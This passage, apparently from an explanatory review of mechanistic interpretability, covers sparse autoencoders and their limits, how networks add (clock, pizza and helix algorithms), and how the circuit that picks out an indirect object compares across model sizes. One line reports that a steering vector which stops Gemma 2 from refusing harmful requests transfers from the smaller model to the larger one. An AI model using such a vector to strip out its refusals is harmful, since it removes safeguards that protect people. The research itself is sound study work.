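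The autoencoders did not fully account for the production model's activity, though they explained at least 65% of its variance. That figure is not comparable with the 79% for the one-layer transformer, which measures the effect on predictions. Larger autoencoders also wasted more of their capacity. In a sample of 10 million tokens, about 2% of the features in the smallest autoencoder were never active, compared with 65% in the largest. A 32-fold increase in size produced only about 11 times as many working features.

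Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of how many features Claude contained, but thought the number they had found was probably short by orders of magnitude. They expected that finding them all with the same method would take much more computation than training the language model itself. They also suspected that large networks spread some features over several layers, which an autoencoder trained at one layer cannot fully capture. A one-layer network does not have this problem, so the earlier success could not have revealed it.

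Even a full list of features would not explain how they work together. Because features overlap, the network's weights connect many unrelated features. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these accidental connections a central obstacle to moving from explaining a single output to explaining the network in general.

### Weak results on practical tasks

By 2025 researchers were asking whether the features could do anything that simpler tools could not. The simpler tool is usually a linear probe, a single direction fitted to examples that people have labelled, such as harmful and harmless requests.

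Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested autoencoders and probes on detecting harmful intent in requests unlike those used to fit them. The autoencoders did worse than the probes, which also took little compute. Partly because of this result, the team made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared sparse autoencoders with ordinary methods on a large collection of datasets. Autoencoders sometimes did better on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent gain. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they describe how promising results repeatedly disappeared once they compared against a stronger method. They had wanted the autoencoders to do well, which makes the negative result more credible.

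Defenders can reply that this is the wrong comparison, because a probe needs labelled examples of something the researcher already has in mind, whereas an autoencoder can find features nobody thought to look for. Templeton and colleagues, for example, unexpectedly found a feature for internal conflict while studying deception. They also built simple probes from the same few examples they had used to pick out features. In most cases those probes failed to steer Claude as intended, even where the features succeeded. With so few examples, though, the comparison favoured the autoencoder, which had already been trained.

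Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even the network's true features might be only slightly better than probes at such tasks. If so, the autoencoders' weak scores are poor evidence against superposition, though they are still evidence against using autoencoders to detect known problems in practice.

### Has the autoencoder found the right features?

Nobody has a list of a real language model's true features to check an autoencoder's results against. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore created artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. They set each autoencoder to learn exactly the same number of features.

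When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of autoencoder all explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. The autoencoders mainly found the most frequent features, which account for most of the variance. An autoencoder that explains 65% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet could likewise miss many of the model's features.

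The researchers then trained autoencoders on Gemma 2, a Google language model with 2 billion weights, while holding part of each autoencoder at or near random values. In one version, every feature's direction had to stay within 37 degrees of its random starting direction. These restricted autoencoders scored almost as well as fully trained ones on the standard tests.

| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
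|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of activity | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Readability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing specific facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these tests are not enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. This is consistent with the earlier control by Bricken and colleagues, who randomised the transformer but let the autoencoder learn. A trained language model may have so much structure that even poorly chosen directions pick some of it up. If so, a readable feature is weak evidence that the network uses that direction.

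*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) accepts the theory of superposition and attributes the problem to the autoencoder. In its toy example, an autoencoder fails to recover superposed variables that a method called sparse coding recovers. An autoencoder computes all its feature strengths in one step, while sparse coding searches for a small set of directions that fits each pattern of activity. Bricken and colleagues had deliberately avoided such searches because a strong enough one might recover information that the language model itself cannot use. The new evidence also comes from a toy example, so it is open to the same doubts about scale.

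A deeper objection is that some features may not be single directions. The days of the week form a cycle, so a network could store them as points around a circle, which takes two dimensions. Networks that learn to add can also arrange numbers in circles. An autoencoder that looks for separate directions would break such a circle into pieces. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, cite several studies that found features of this kind and consider it unlikely that every feature is a direction.

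Apparent exceptions have sometimes disappeared once researchers found a better description. One group found that a network trained on the board game Othello did not seem to store the colour of each piece as a direction. Neel Nanda and colleagues then showed that it did use directions, but for "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white. Such cases make it hard to say how common the real exceptions are.

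### Moving directions from small networks to large ones

If small and large networks store similar features, a researcher could find a direction in a small network, with less compute, and use it in a large one. The two networks have different numbers of dimensions, so the researcher first runs the same text through both and fits a linear map from the small network's activity to the large one's. The map also transfers steering vectors, which are directions that change a network's behaviour when added to its activity.

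Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, moved steering vectors from the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 to the 9-billion-parameter version. A vector that stops the smaller model from refusing harmful requests had much the same effect on the larger model as a vector found in the larger model itself. The two kinds of vector also had similar effects on a range of multiple-choice tasks.

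Chen and colleagues had more mixed results with the same two networks. They used steering vectors to make the networks answer in other European languages. Some vectors transferred well and others hardly at all, and those for languages common in the data did better. Vectors for following instructions about format worked less well. In a pair of older networks, features that track sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while features for meaning tended to transfer either well or badly.

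Whole autoencoders transferred less well. Moving one from the smaller Gemma to the larger raised the unexplained variance from 21% to 42%. This is partly because a linear map from a small space can reach only as many dimensions as that space has. It therefore misses the larger network's extra dimensions, which Chen and colleagues suggest the network may use mostly for more specific meanings. A transferred autoencoder was still a good starting point for further training. In another pair of networks, starting from one took 30 to 50% less computation than training from scratch to reach the same high accuracy.

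Bello and colleagues did not settle how large a difference in size such transfers could work across. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, tried a much larger difference, from a Qwen3 language model with 1.7 billion weights to others in the same family with up to 235 billion. These are reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer and often stop to check it. Vitenko used a tool that translates a network's activity into text and back. At 35 points in one solution where the small model was about to write an expression of doubt, he changed the text to a prediction that the model would continue. The average change in activity gave him a direction that shortens the working.

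The table gives the direction's effects on 400 mathematics questions and on 128 harder competition problems. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points.

| Weights | Text saved, 400 questions | Change in accuracy, 400 questions | Change in accuracy, competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 30% | −2.1 | −7.0 |
| 8 billion | 32% | −0.1 | −3.2 |
| 30 billion | 30% | −0.6 | −5.4 |
| 235 billion | 35% | −0.8 | −5.6 |

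Random directions sent through the same maps made the answers longer, so the maps alone did not cause the shorter answers. On the models with 8 and 30 billion weights, the transferred direction shortened answers more than one built in the large model by a standard method. But Vitenko had to tune the direction's strength for each model, and the largest needed twice the strength of the two middle ones. The experiment also covers only one family of models and one kind of task.

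Reading the larger models through the small one worked much less well. After translating activity into text and back, the tool recovered 63% of the variance in the small model but only 33 to 39% in the models with 8 and 30 billion weights. Its descriptions were mostly about the text a model had just processed, and they only faintly reflected differences in how likely the small and large models were to start doubting. Vitenko needed only one direction to transfer between models for steering, but reading the large model requires most of them to transfer.

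## Addition in a one-layer network and in large language models

Addition is a good task for studying how a network calculates with its features, because the right answers are known and there are several ways to reach them. Researchers first reverse-engineered a network with about 230,000 weights and later examined language models with billions.

### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and learned to get nearly all the others right.

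Its method is now called the clock algorithm, because a clock face adds modulo 12 in the same way. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. They add up to 390 degrees, a full turn plus 30 degrees, which is 1 o'clock.

The network cannot add angles directly, because it stores each number n as a pair of coordinates, cos(wn) and sin(wn), where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers. It gets the coordinates of the sum by multiplying:

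cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For 10 and 3 on the clock face, the first line gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and the second gives (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the coordinates of 30 degrees. The network then gives every possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c))

The score is highest when c is the right answer, where it equals 1. But the neighbouring answers score 0.87 on a clock face and more than 0.998 on a circle of 113 numbers, so a little noise could produce a wrong answer. The network therefore uses several circles with different angles between neighbouring numbers and adds up the scores. The table shows how the clock-face scores change when a second circle is added, on which neighbouring hours are 150 degrees apart.

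| Possible answer to 10 + 3 | Score from one circle | Score from two circles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 12 or 2 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| 11 or 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10 or 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 9 or 5 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| 8 or 6 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 7 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

The right answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer grows from 0.13 to 1. The trained network used five circles, with steps of 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a full turn.

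### Removing the frequencies

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by splitting the network's scores into waves of different frequencies and deleting some of them. Deleting any one of the five frequencies raised the loss sharply, while deleting any other did no harm. When they deleted everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest had only been adding noise.

They also removed the ten directions that carry the circles, a sine and a cosine for each circle, from the neurons' activity. The loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that results from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Few explanations of a trained network have passed such strict tests.

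The experiment also showed that gradual change inside a network can precede a sudden jump in its test score. The network memorised its training sums during the first 1,400 passes through the data. Over the next 8,000 passes the circles formed, but the loss on new sums stayed high. It dropped only when weight decay removed the memorised answers. The researchers could follow the circles' growth because they already knew which frequencies the finished network used, but they could not predict when the jump would come.

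### The clock and the pizza

The first reason for caution about generalising from this network came from other networks of about the same size. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. In some, they replaced attention, which can multiply one input by another, with a fixed average. These networks also placed numbers on circles and got every sum right, but used a different algorithm, which the paper calls the pizza.

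The pizza algorithm takes the point midway between the two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 10 and 3 lies on the line through half past 12 and half past 6. So do the midpoints of 11 and 2, 12 and 1, and 8 and 5, which all add up to 1 modulo 12. The line therefore identifies the answer, and the network can find the line without multiplying its inputs. The score becomes

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

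The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. For numbers on opposite sides of the clock, such as 1 and 7, this distance is zero and the method fails, so the network needs several circles, with some working where others fail. Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in one network and found that the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

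They then varied the strength of attention between none and full. Networks switched sharply from pizza to clock as attention grew stronger, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. At some intermediate strengths, widening a network would therefore change its algorithm from clock to pizza, but its accuracy would stay at 100%, so a test score would not reveal this scale effect.

Many networks used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that learned the task arranged their numbers in circles by a strict test. For networks with two to four layers, the share was 6% to 12%. Nanda and colleagues found broadly similar results in networks of different depths, so the share that form circles probably depends on the training settings and on how strictly researchers define a circle.

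The clock and the pizza can count as the same algorithm or as different ones, depending partly on the level of detail. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after several divisions. In one pizza network, a group of neurons favoured answers about four apart. Other groups favoured answers with other spacings, and all the groups together singled out the right answer.

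The choice of analysis can also make a familiar method look new. Multiplication modulo 113 had seemed to require a messier algorithm than addition, one that used many frequencies at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this apparent complexity came from using a mathematical transform suited to addition. A transform suited to multiplication reveals that a one-layer network multiplies by adding exponents, as people once did with logarithm tables.

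### Helices in mid-sized language models

A language model learns addition from ordinary text, along with everything else. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the clock in three models with 6 to 8 billion weights: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tested the models on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right, respectively.

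In all three models, the activity for a number a was close to a combination of a straight line, which grows with a, and four circles, on which numbers repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. The circle with period 10 gives the last digit, and the one with period 2 separates odd from even. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so the researchers called the structure a generalised helix. The line is needed to distinguish numbers such as 14 and 114, which are at the same point on all four circles.

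To check that GPT-J used the helix, researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number and replaced its activity for that number with the fitted helix for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's score by 7.21, which is 86% of the 8.34 increase from inserting the real activity. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised the score by only 3.09.

They then followed the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carried the helices for the two numbers to the end of the prompt. Layers 14 to 18 combined them into a helix for the sum, and later layers turned it into an answer. About 1% of the neurons were enough to complete 80% of the test prompts. Replacing the inputs of these neurons with fitted waves kept roughly 75% of the performance.

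Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the central step, which turns two helices into one, so they did not show that GPT-J multiplies sines and cosines as the clock requires. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama than in the other two models. For some other tasks, including division and multiplication, the helix did worse than a general-purpose summary of the activity, which suggests that the models also store numbers in other ways.

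### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku without starting from a particular algorithm. They used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to train a replacement network, with 30 million features, that imitated part of Claude's processing. They then traced which features influenced which others in producing an answer.

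For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths. One approximated the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92. The other computed the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. The only number within five of 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer without carrying a 1.

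When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, including carrying the 1. A language model learns to explain arithmetic from explanations in its training text, and these don't necessarily match the method it uses internally.

The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in astronomical tables, in columns of costs and in academic references. In one reference, to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Claude had to predict the year of publication. The journal's volume numbers count from 1959, so the year was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, Claude predicted 1998. This is strong evidence that Claude uses the feature to add, because changing it inside Claude changed the last digit from 5 to 8, as expected.

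Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and published successful cases. Even for these, they estimated that they had found only a small part of what the model was doing. Their method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it cannot fully explain how Claude recognises that a reference requires addition.

### One algorithm or many rules of thumb?

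The two paths fit the earlier account in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), which proposed that language models add using a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a pattern in the numbers and promote answers that match it. This account overlaps with the clock, though the two seem to conflict. A neuron that responds to every tenth sum is both part of a circle with period 10 and a rule of thumb about last digits. Claude's rough path resembles the straight part of the helix.

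The accounts differ more in their predictions for longer numbers. A general procedure for addition should work on them, while a collection of learned patterns may not. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that a Llama model with 1 billion weights, trained further on arithmetic, clearly represented the last digits of the two numbers being added but barely represented the last digit of their sum. Even when this representation improved, accuracy collapsed on numbers longer than those in training. This favours the learned-patterns account, though a model may also fail on longer numbers because it cannot represent them properly.

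Language models may use carrying in longer sums. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) examined models adding several multi-digit numbers. Their internal states formed groups by the next digit of the answer, and each group was subdivided by the amount carried from the column to the right. The path that avoids carrying in 36 + 59 may therefore not be typical of harder sums.

### Months that do not go round in a circle

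Modular addition comes up in ordinary language, for example when someone asks which month is six months after August. Language models store the months in a circle, so they might find the answer by rotating around it, as the small network does. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on Llama 3.1 8B and found it was wrong.

Llama first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. The researchers showed this by moving activity between prompts. When they inserted the activity for "6 + 8" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer February. Inserting activity from the question about August into an ordinary sum made Llama answer 14, or sometimes 114. Counting answers that were too high by 100, Llama gave the expected number in more than 60% of these cases, and it never answered with a month.

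The researchers found a circle of months where the prompt named the month, but they could not reliably find one at the place where the addition happened until several layers later. The addition relied on circles with decimal periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The model used the same 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons, for ordinary sums and for months, weekdays and hours. Each cluster of these neurons handled one period. These findings supplied some of the detail about Llama that Kantamneni and Tegmark had lacked.

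The method also explained some of Llama's mistakes. Llama often got "twenty months after October" wrong, but its activity frequently contained the correct sum, 30. In those cases, Llama made the error when converting the number to a month.

### What the small network predicted

Results from the one-layer network led to the useful and correct prediction that language models would store numbers on several circles and use them to add. But finding the circles is weaker evidence for the clock than it first seemed. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model examined, in older word representations that do no arithmetic, and even in a plain count of how often each number appears in text.

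They also trained networks of about 300 million weights on the same text. An older design, the LSTM, had a stronger signal at period 10 than a transformer, but a simple classifier could read a number's last digit from it no better than chance. With the transformer, the classifier scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. A periodic signal shows only that the network represents numbers with different last digits differently on average, and variation among numbers with the same last digit can hide this difference. Last digits were also readable in models with 124 million to 671 billion weights, so this part of the finding holds over a wide range of sizes. The experiments that changed a model's activity to test how it adds covered a much narrower range, and none used a model that writes out its working before it answers.

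The small network could not have revealed the path for estimating a sum's rough size, because such an estimate is useless in addition modulo 113, where 112 is next to 0. The network also learned only one task, so nothing in its training favored decimal periods or sharing its circles with other tasks. These differences come from the task and the training data, and they might have appeared even in a language model as small as this network. They resemble the wind tunnel errors that engineers mistook for scale effects when something besides the Reynolds number had changed.

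Fu and colleagues came closer to separating these causes by training networks on ordinary addition from scratch. When the answer needed several tokens, the networks developed circles. Each token held three digits, so predicting the last one required computing the sum modulo 1,000. When the answer fitted into one token, circles formed only with some training algorithms. A small network can therefore be a good guide to a large one if their tasks make the same demands, but training on a modular sum alone does not ensure this.

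Researchers would probably have found the two paths in Claude without the small network, because Lindsey and colleagues chose a method that assumed as little as possible about what they would find. Kantamneni and Tegmark, however, knew to look for a helix of the sum at the end of the prompt because they had taken the clock from Nanda and colleagues. Without it, researchers might still have noticed the periodic signals, but they would have had less reason to connect them with addition. Feucht and colleagues also needed the small network's algorithm as a hypothesis, even though their experiments showed that Llama does not use it for arithmetic with months.

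## One circuit traced through language models of different sizes

A language model given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". They have looked for the circuit behind it in models with 124 million to 32 billion weights, so the circuit is one of the few findings we can follow across model sizes, as engineers followed the drag of a sphere across Reynolds numbers.

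In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 small does the task. This early OpenAI model has 124 million weights and 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. It scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of the test sentences, which were made by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The right name's average lead was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

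### Swapping activity between sentences

Researchers test claims about circuits mainly by activation patching. They run the model on two sentences with different right answers, such as the one above and a copy that ends "Mary gave a drink to", where the answer is John. They then run the first sentence again, but replace one head's output with its output from the second. If Mary's lead over John shrinks or reverses, that head carries information that affects the answer. Feucht and colleagues used the same technique when they moved Llama's activity for "6 + 8" into a question about months.

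Wang and colleagues replaced the head's output with outputs from sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated. Setting the output to zero is simpler, but it gave them noisy results, and later parts of the network may rely on the head's average output even when that average has nothing to do with the names.

Ordinary patching measures a head's total effect, including its effect through later heads. To learn which heads feed into which, Wang and colleagues changed only the direct path from one head to another, or from a head to the output. They started at the output and worked backwards.

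The circuit they found has 26 heads. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before, and where. At the end of the sentence, four inhibition heads read this record and make later heads attend less to John. Three name movers then attend to the remaining name, Mary, and raise its score. The inhibition heads pass on both John's position and the name itself, but the position matters more than twice as much as the name. *MIB* (2025), which describes a benchmark for interpretability methods, reports similar proportions on a new set of sentences.

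The circuit kept 87% of the original lead when every other head was replaced by its average. If GPT-2 finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, as the circuit suggests, it should make mistakes when Mary is repeated too. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 preferred John 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated John.

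The account is still incomplete. Removing all three name movers cut the lead by only 5%, because backup heads that normally do something else took over the copying. A patching experiment can miss an important head if another head compensates for it. Wang and colleagues also searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the whole model differently. In the worst case, the circuit's lead and the model's lead differed by 3.09, almost as much as the original lead, so the model must have had other ways to do the task.

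### From 160 million to 2.8 billion weights

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for the same circuit in Pythia, a family of open models all trained on the same text. Pythia's developers published 154 snapshots of each model, so the researchers could follow circuits through 300 billion tokens of training. They traced the circuits for four simple tasks in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. The smallest model never learned to pick the right name, so the comparison for that task starts at 160 million weights.

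Name movers appeared at about the same point in training at every model size, after 2 to 8 billion tokens and during or just before the rise in performance. The algorithm was also broadly stable. At each step of the circuit, Tigges and colleagues compared the damage from patching the expected heads with the damage from patching every head that could affect that step. Later in training and in larger models, the expected heads generally accounted for more than half of the damage at each step, and more than 70% at the last step.

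The individual heads were much less stable. In the model with 160 million weights, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion, but other heads took its place and performance held up. Larger models also tended to have circuits with more parts, with a correlation of 0.72 between circuit size and model size for this task. The 160-million-weight model lacked the heads that directly detect a duplicate name, which the larger models had. Heads that lower the scores of names already in the sentence helped Pythia but worked against the right answer in GPT-2 small.

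These results support transfer within one family over a 17-fold range of sizes. But if the expected heads account for 60% of a step, a second method could account for part of the remaining 40% in a larger model.

### Same algorithm, different parts

The claim that two models use the same algorithm is much weaker than the claim that they use the same parts. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) notes that a head's place within its layer is arbitrary. The sixth head of a layer is no better suited to copying names than the fourth, so the fourth may do the copying after a second training run. A researcher who knows that some late heads copy the unrepeated name can use that knowledge to find them in another model, but a monitoring tool attached to one particular head would have to be rebuilt for each model.

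Trott compared nine training runs at each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. In nearly all the runs, heads that attend to the previous token emerged after roughly 2 billion tokens, somewhat earlier in the larger models. The positions of these heads in the model varied considerably more than the timing.

The number of heads involved can differ even between models of the same size. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest set of heads that could switch a model's answer when patched. GPT-2 small needed three, while five models with the same design but a different training recipe needed two each. With a stricter threshold, models that differed only in their random starting weights needed two or three. All six models were at least 98.9% accurate. In one, the number rose from two to three and fell back during the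 second half of training. A difference of one head between a small model and a large one is therefore not evidence of a scale effect.

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, found larger differences among three models that each use about a billion weights per token. Xu selected heads by what they attend to, then replaced their outputs with averages. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in how often each model ranked the right name first.

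| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Name movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |

The most important kind of head was different in each model. Xu's result for Pythia's name movers seems to contradict Tigges and colleagues, but backup heads may explain part of the disagreement. Removing the name movers and inhibition heads together lowered Pythia's score by 53 points and made it rank the wrong name above the right one, a much larger effect than the results of removing each kind separately would suggest. Xu also reports that GPT-2 small cannot do the task, but Wang and He both found near-perfect scores, so something was probably wrong with Xu's test of that model.

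Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, found more agreement between models by studying directions in their activity instead of heads. In six models from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5 32B, he looked for small sets of directions at two places, the repeated name and the end of the sentence. Keeping only those directions, between 16 and 143 per model, preserved the behaviour, and removing them brought performance close to chance. Reversing the activity along them at either place reversed the answer in all six models.

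Schiffman then fitted a linear map that predicts how a change at the repeated name alters the activity at the end. A map fitted to one model and translated into another's directions predicted 60% of the second model's response on average, compared with 77% for the second model's own map. This is good evidence that the step from "John is repeated" to "choose Mary" persists across a 250-fold increase in size. However, a linear map is a coarser description than a circuit of heads, so two models can share one more easily.

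Work on other circuits also shows a mixture of similarities and differences between models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a circuit in Qwen2.5 models whose main features reappeared in four other open models of 0.6 to 3 billion weights. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that three models of about 3 to 4 billion weights use the same algorithm to learn from examples in the prompt. However, the heads that read the examples are in layers 14 to 27 of 28 in Llama and layers 21 to 29 of 36 in Qwen.

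### Attention design and size

Models of the same size can differ this much, so something other than size must matter. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that the difference comes from the design of the attention heads. A head compares a query with a key for each earlier token and collects values from the tokens that match. In standard attention, each head has its own keys and values, while in grouped-query attention, several heads share one set, which saves memory.

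Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The table lists the models by size and shows how many removals it took to cut performance on each task by 80%.

| Task | Pythia 160M, 1.4B, 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | unable, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
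| Recalling facts | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

A removal does not mean the same thing in both families. In Qwen, removing one shared set of keys and values disables every head that uses it. That is six heads, or half of a layer's attention, in the 1.5-billion-weight model and seven heads in the other two. Six removals in the largest Qwen could therefore disable up to 42 heads, more than the 28 it took to break the largest Pythia.

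Researchers who removed or patched heads one at a time in other models with grouped attention did not find such concentrated circuits. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* reports that none of 288 heads tested in Llama 3.2 3B had more than a slight effect. *Test, then Route* (2026) reports that the strongest name mover in Gemma 3 4B accounted for only 27% of the swing between the two names. The two families in Venkatesh's comparison also differ in training text, training method and how they split words into tokens. Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the effect of attention would require models that differ only in attention.

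### A bottleneck in Qwen2.5

Venkatesh reports that the way Qwen2.5 models recall facts, such as the capital of France, changes abruptly with size. Removing all attention in the first layer cut accuracy by 36% in the model with 0.5 billion weights, 97% in the one with 1.5 billion and 93% in the one with 7 billion. In the two larger models, removing a single shared set of keys and values in that layer was enough to cause a large drop. Venkatesh calls the change a phase transition above a critical size.

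Three sizes are too few to establish a threshold. Only one model lies below the supposed threshold, and the next is three times as large, so a gradual change between them would fit the data equally well. Eiffel could raise the air speed a little at a time and watch the drag of a sphere fall, but nobody has measured models between these sizes. There was also only one training run at each size, and the smallest model has fewer layers than the others. Venkatesh gives two figures for how many removals it takes to break recall in the smallest model, eight in the text and one in a table. If the table is correct, the number of removals did not change with size, and only the location of the critical heads moved, from the fifth layer to the first.

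The bottleneck also probably has little to do with recall. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) presents evidence that first-layer attention in GPT-2 helps join pieces of words into whole words. A model without this ability may fail to recall a capital because it can no longer process the question. In a small network described in *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026), every first-layer head became critical by the end of training, apparently because these heads read the input. Xu found that removing randomly chosen early heads from OLMo lowered its score on continuing sequences, such as the days of the week, by an average of 57 points.

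Venkatesh's own results also suggest this. In both larger Qwen models, the set of keys and values that mattered most for facts also mattered most for choosing names, as we would expect if that set were general-purpose. Venkatesh's controls removed heads from other layers. A more telling control would test whether the model could still do other tasks without the critical set. Venkatesh also set the removed values to zero, the method that had given Wang and colleagues noisy results.

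### Multiple choice in a 70-billion-weight model

The most ambitious early attempt to trace a circuit in a large model used Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues had trained to test their scaling law. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues studied how Chinchilla finds the letter that goes with the right answer to a multiple-choice question, leaving aside how it works out the answer. A 7-billion-weight version chose the right letter 26% of the time, about what guessing would give, while the full model chose it 68% of the time.

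The usual methods worked on Chinchilla. Of its 5,120 attention heads and 80 blocks of neurons, 32 heads and 13 blocks accounted for 80% of the direct contributions in favour of the right letter. Patching all 45 together from one question into another transferred most of the model's performance. Some of these heads attended to the correct letter and copied it to the output, much as name movers do with names.

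It was harder to explain what these "correct letter" heads respond to. Lieberum and colleagues found that they could compress each head's queries and keys to three dimensions without losing performance. They guessed that these dimensions represent an item's place in a list, such as "second". If so, the labels themselves should not matter. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The heads seem to use both general information about order and something specific to the usual four letters. Chinchilla itself did badly when the labels were numbers, so that test was of little use for checking the explanation.

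### Tasks that small models can already do

Researchers chose most of these tasks because they are easy. Wang and colleagues wanted a task with a simple, understandable algorithm, and Tigges and colleagues wanted tasks that even small models could learn. All but the weakest Pythia models eventually performed about equally well on those tasks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls choosing easy tasks "streetlight interpretability", after the man who looks for his keys where the light is best, and notes that attempts to study arbitrary circuits have been less successful.

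This selection probably makes transfer look more common than it is. If a small model already does a task almost perfectly, training puts little pressure on a larger one to learn a different method. An engineer who compared tunnel and flight results only for shapes with a constant drag coefficient would also conclude that scale effects were rare. Tigges and colleagues accept that harder tasks, which allow more algorithms, might show different trends. The tasks here also mostly test a single next word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that complex behaviour often unfolds over long generated text, which makes the relevant computations hard to isolate.

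The Chinchilla result partly answers the objection. The smaller versions of Chinchilla could not do the task, but researchers still found important parts of the circuit in the large model. The result cannot show that a circuit transfers, because the small models had no working circuit to compare it with. Any direct comparison needs a task that both models can do, so some of the selection is unavoidable.

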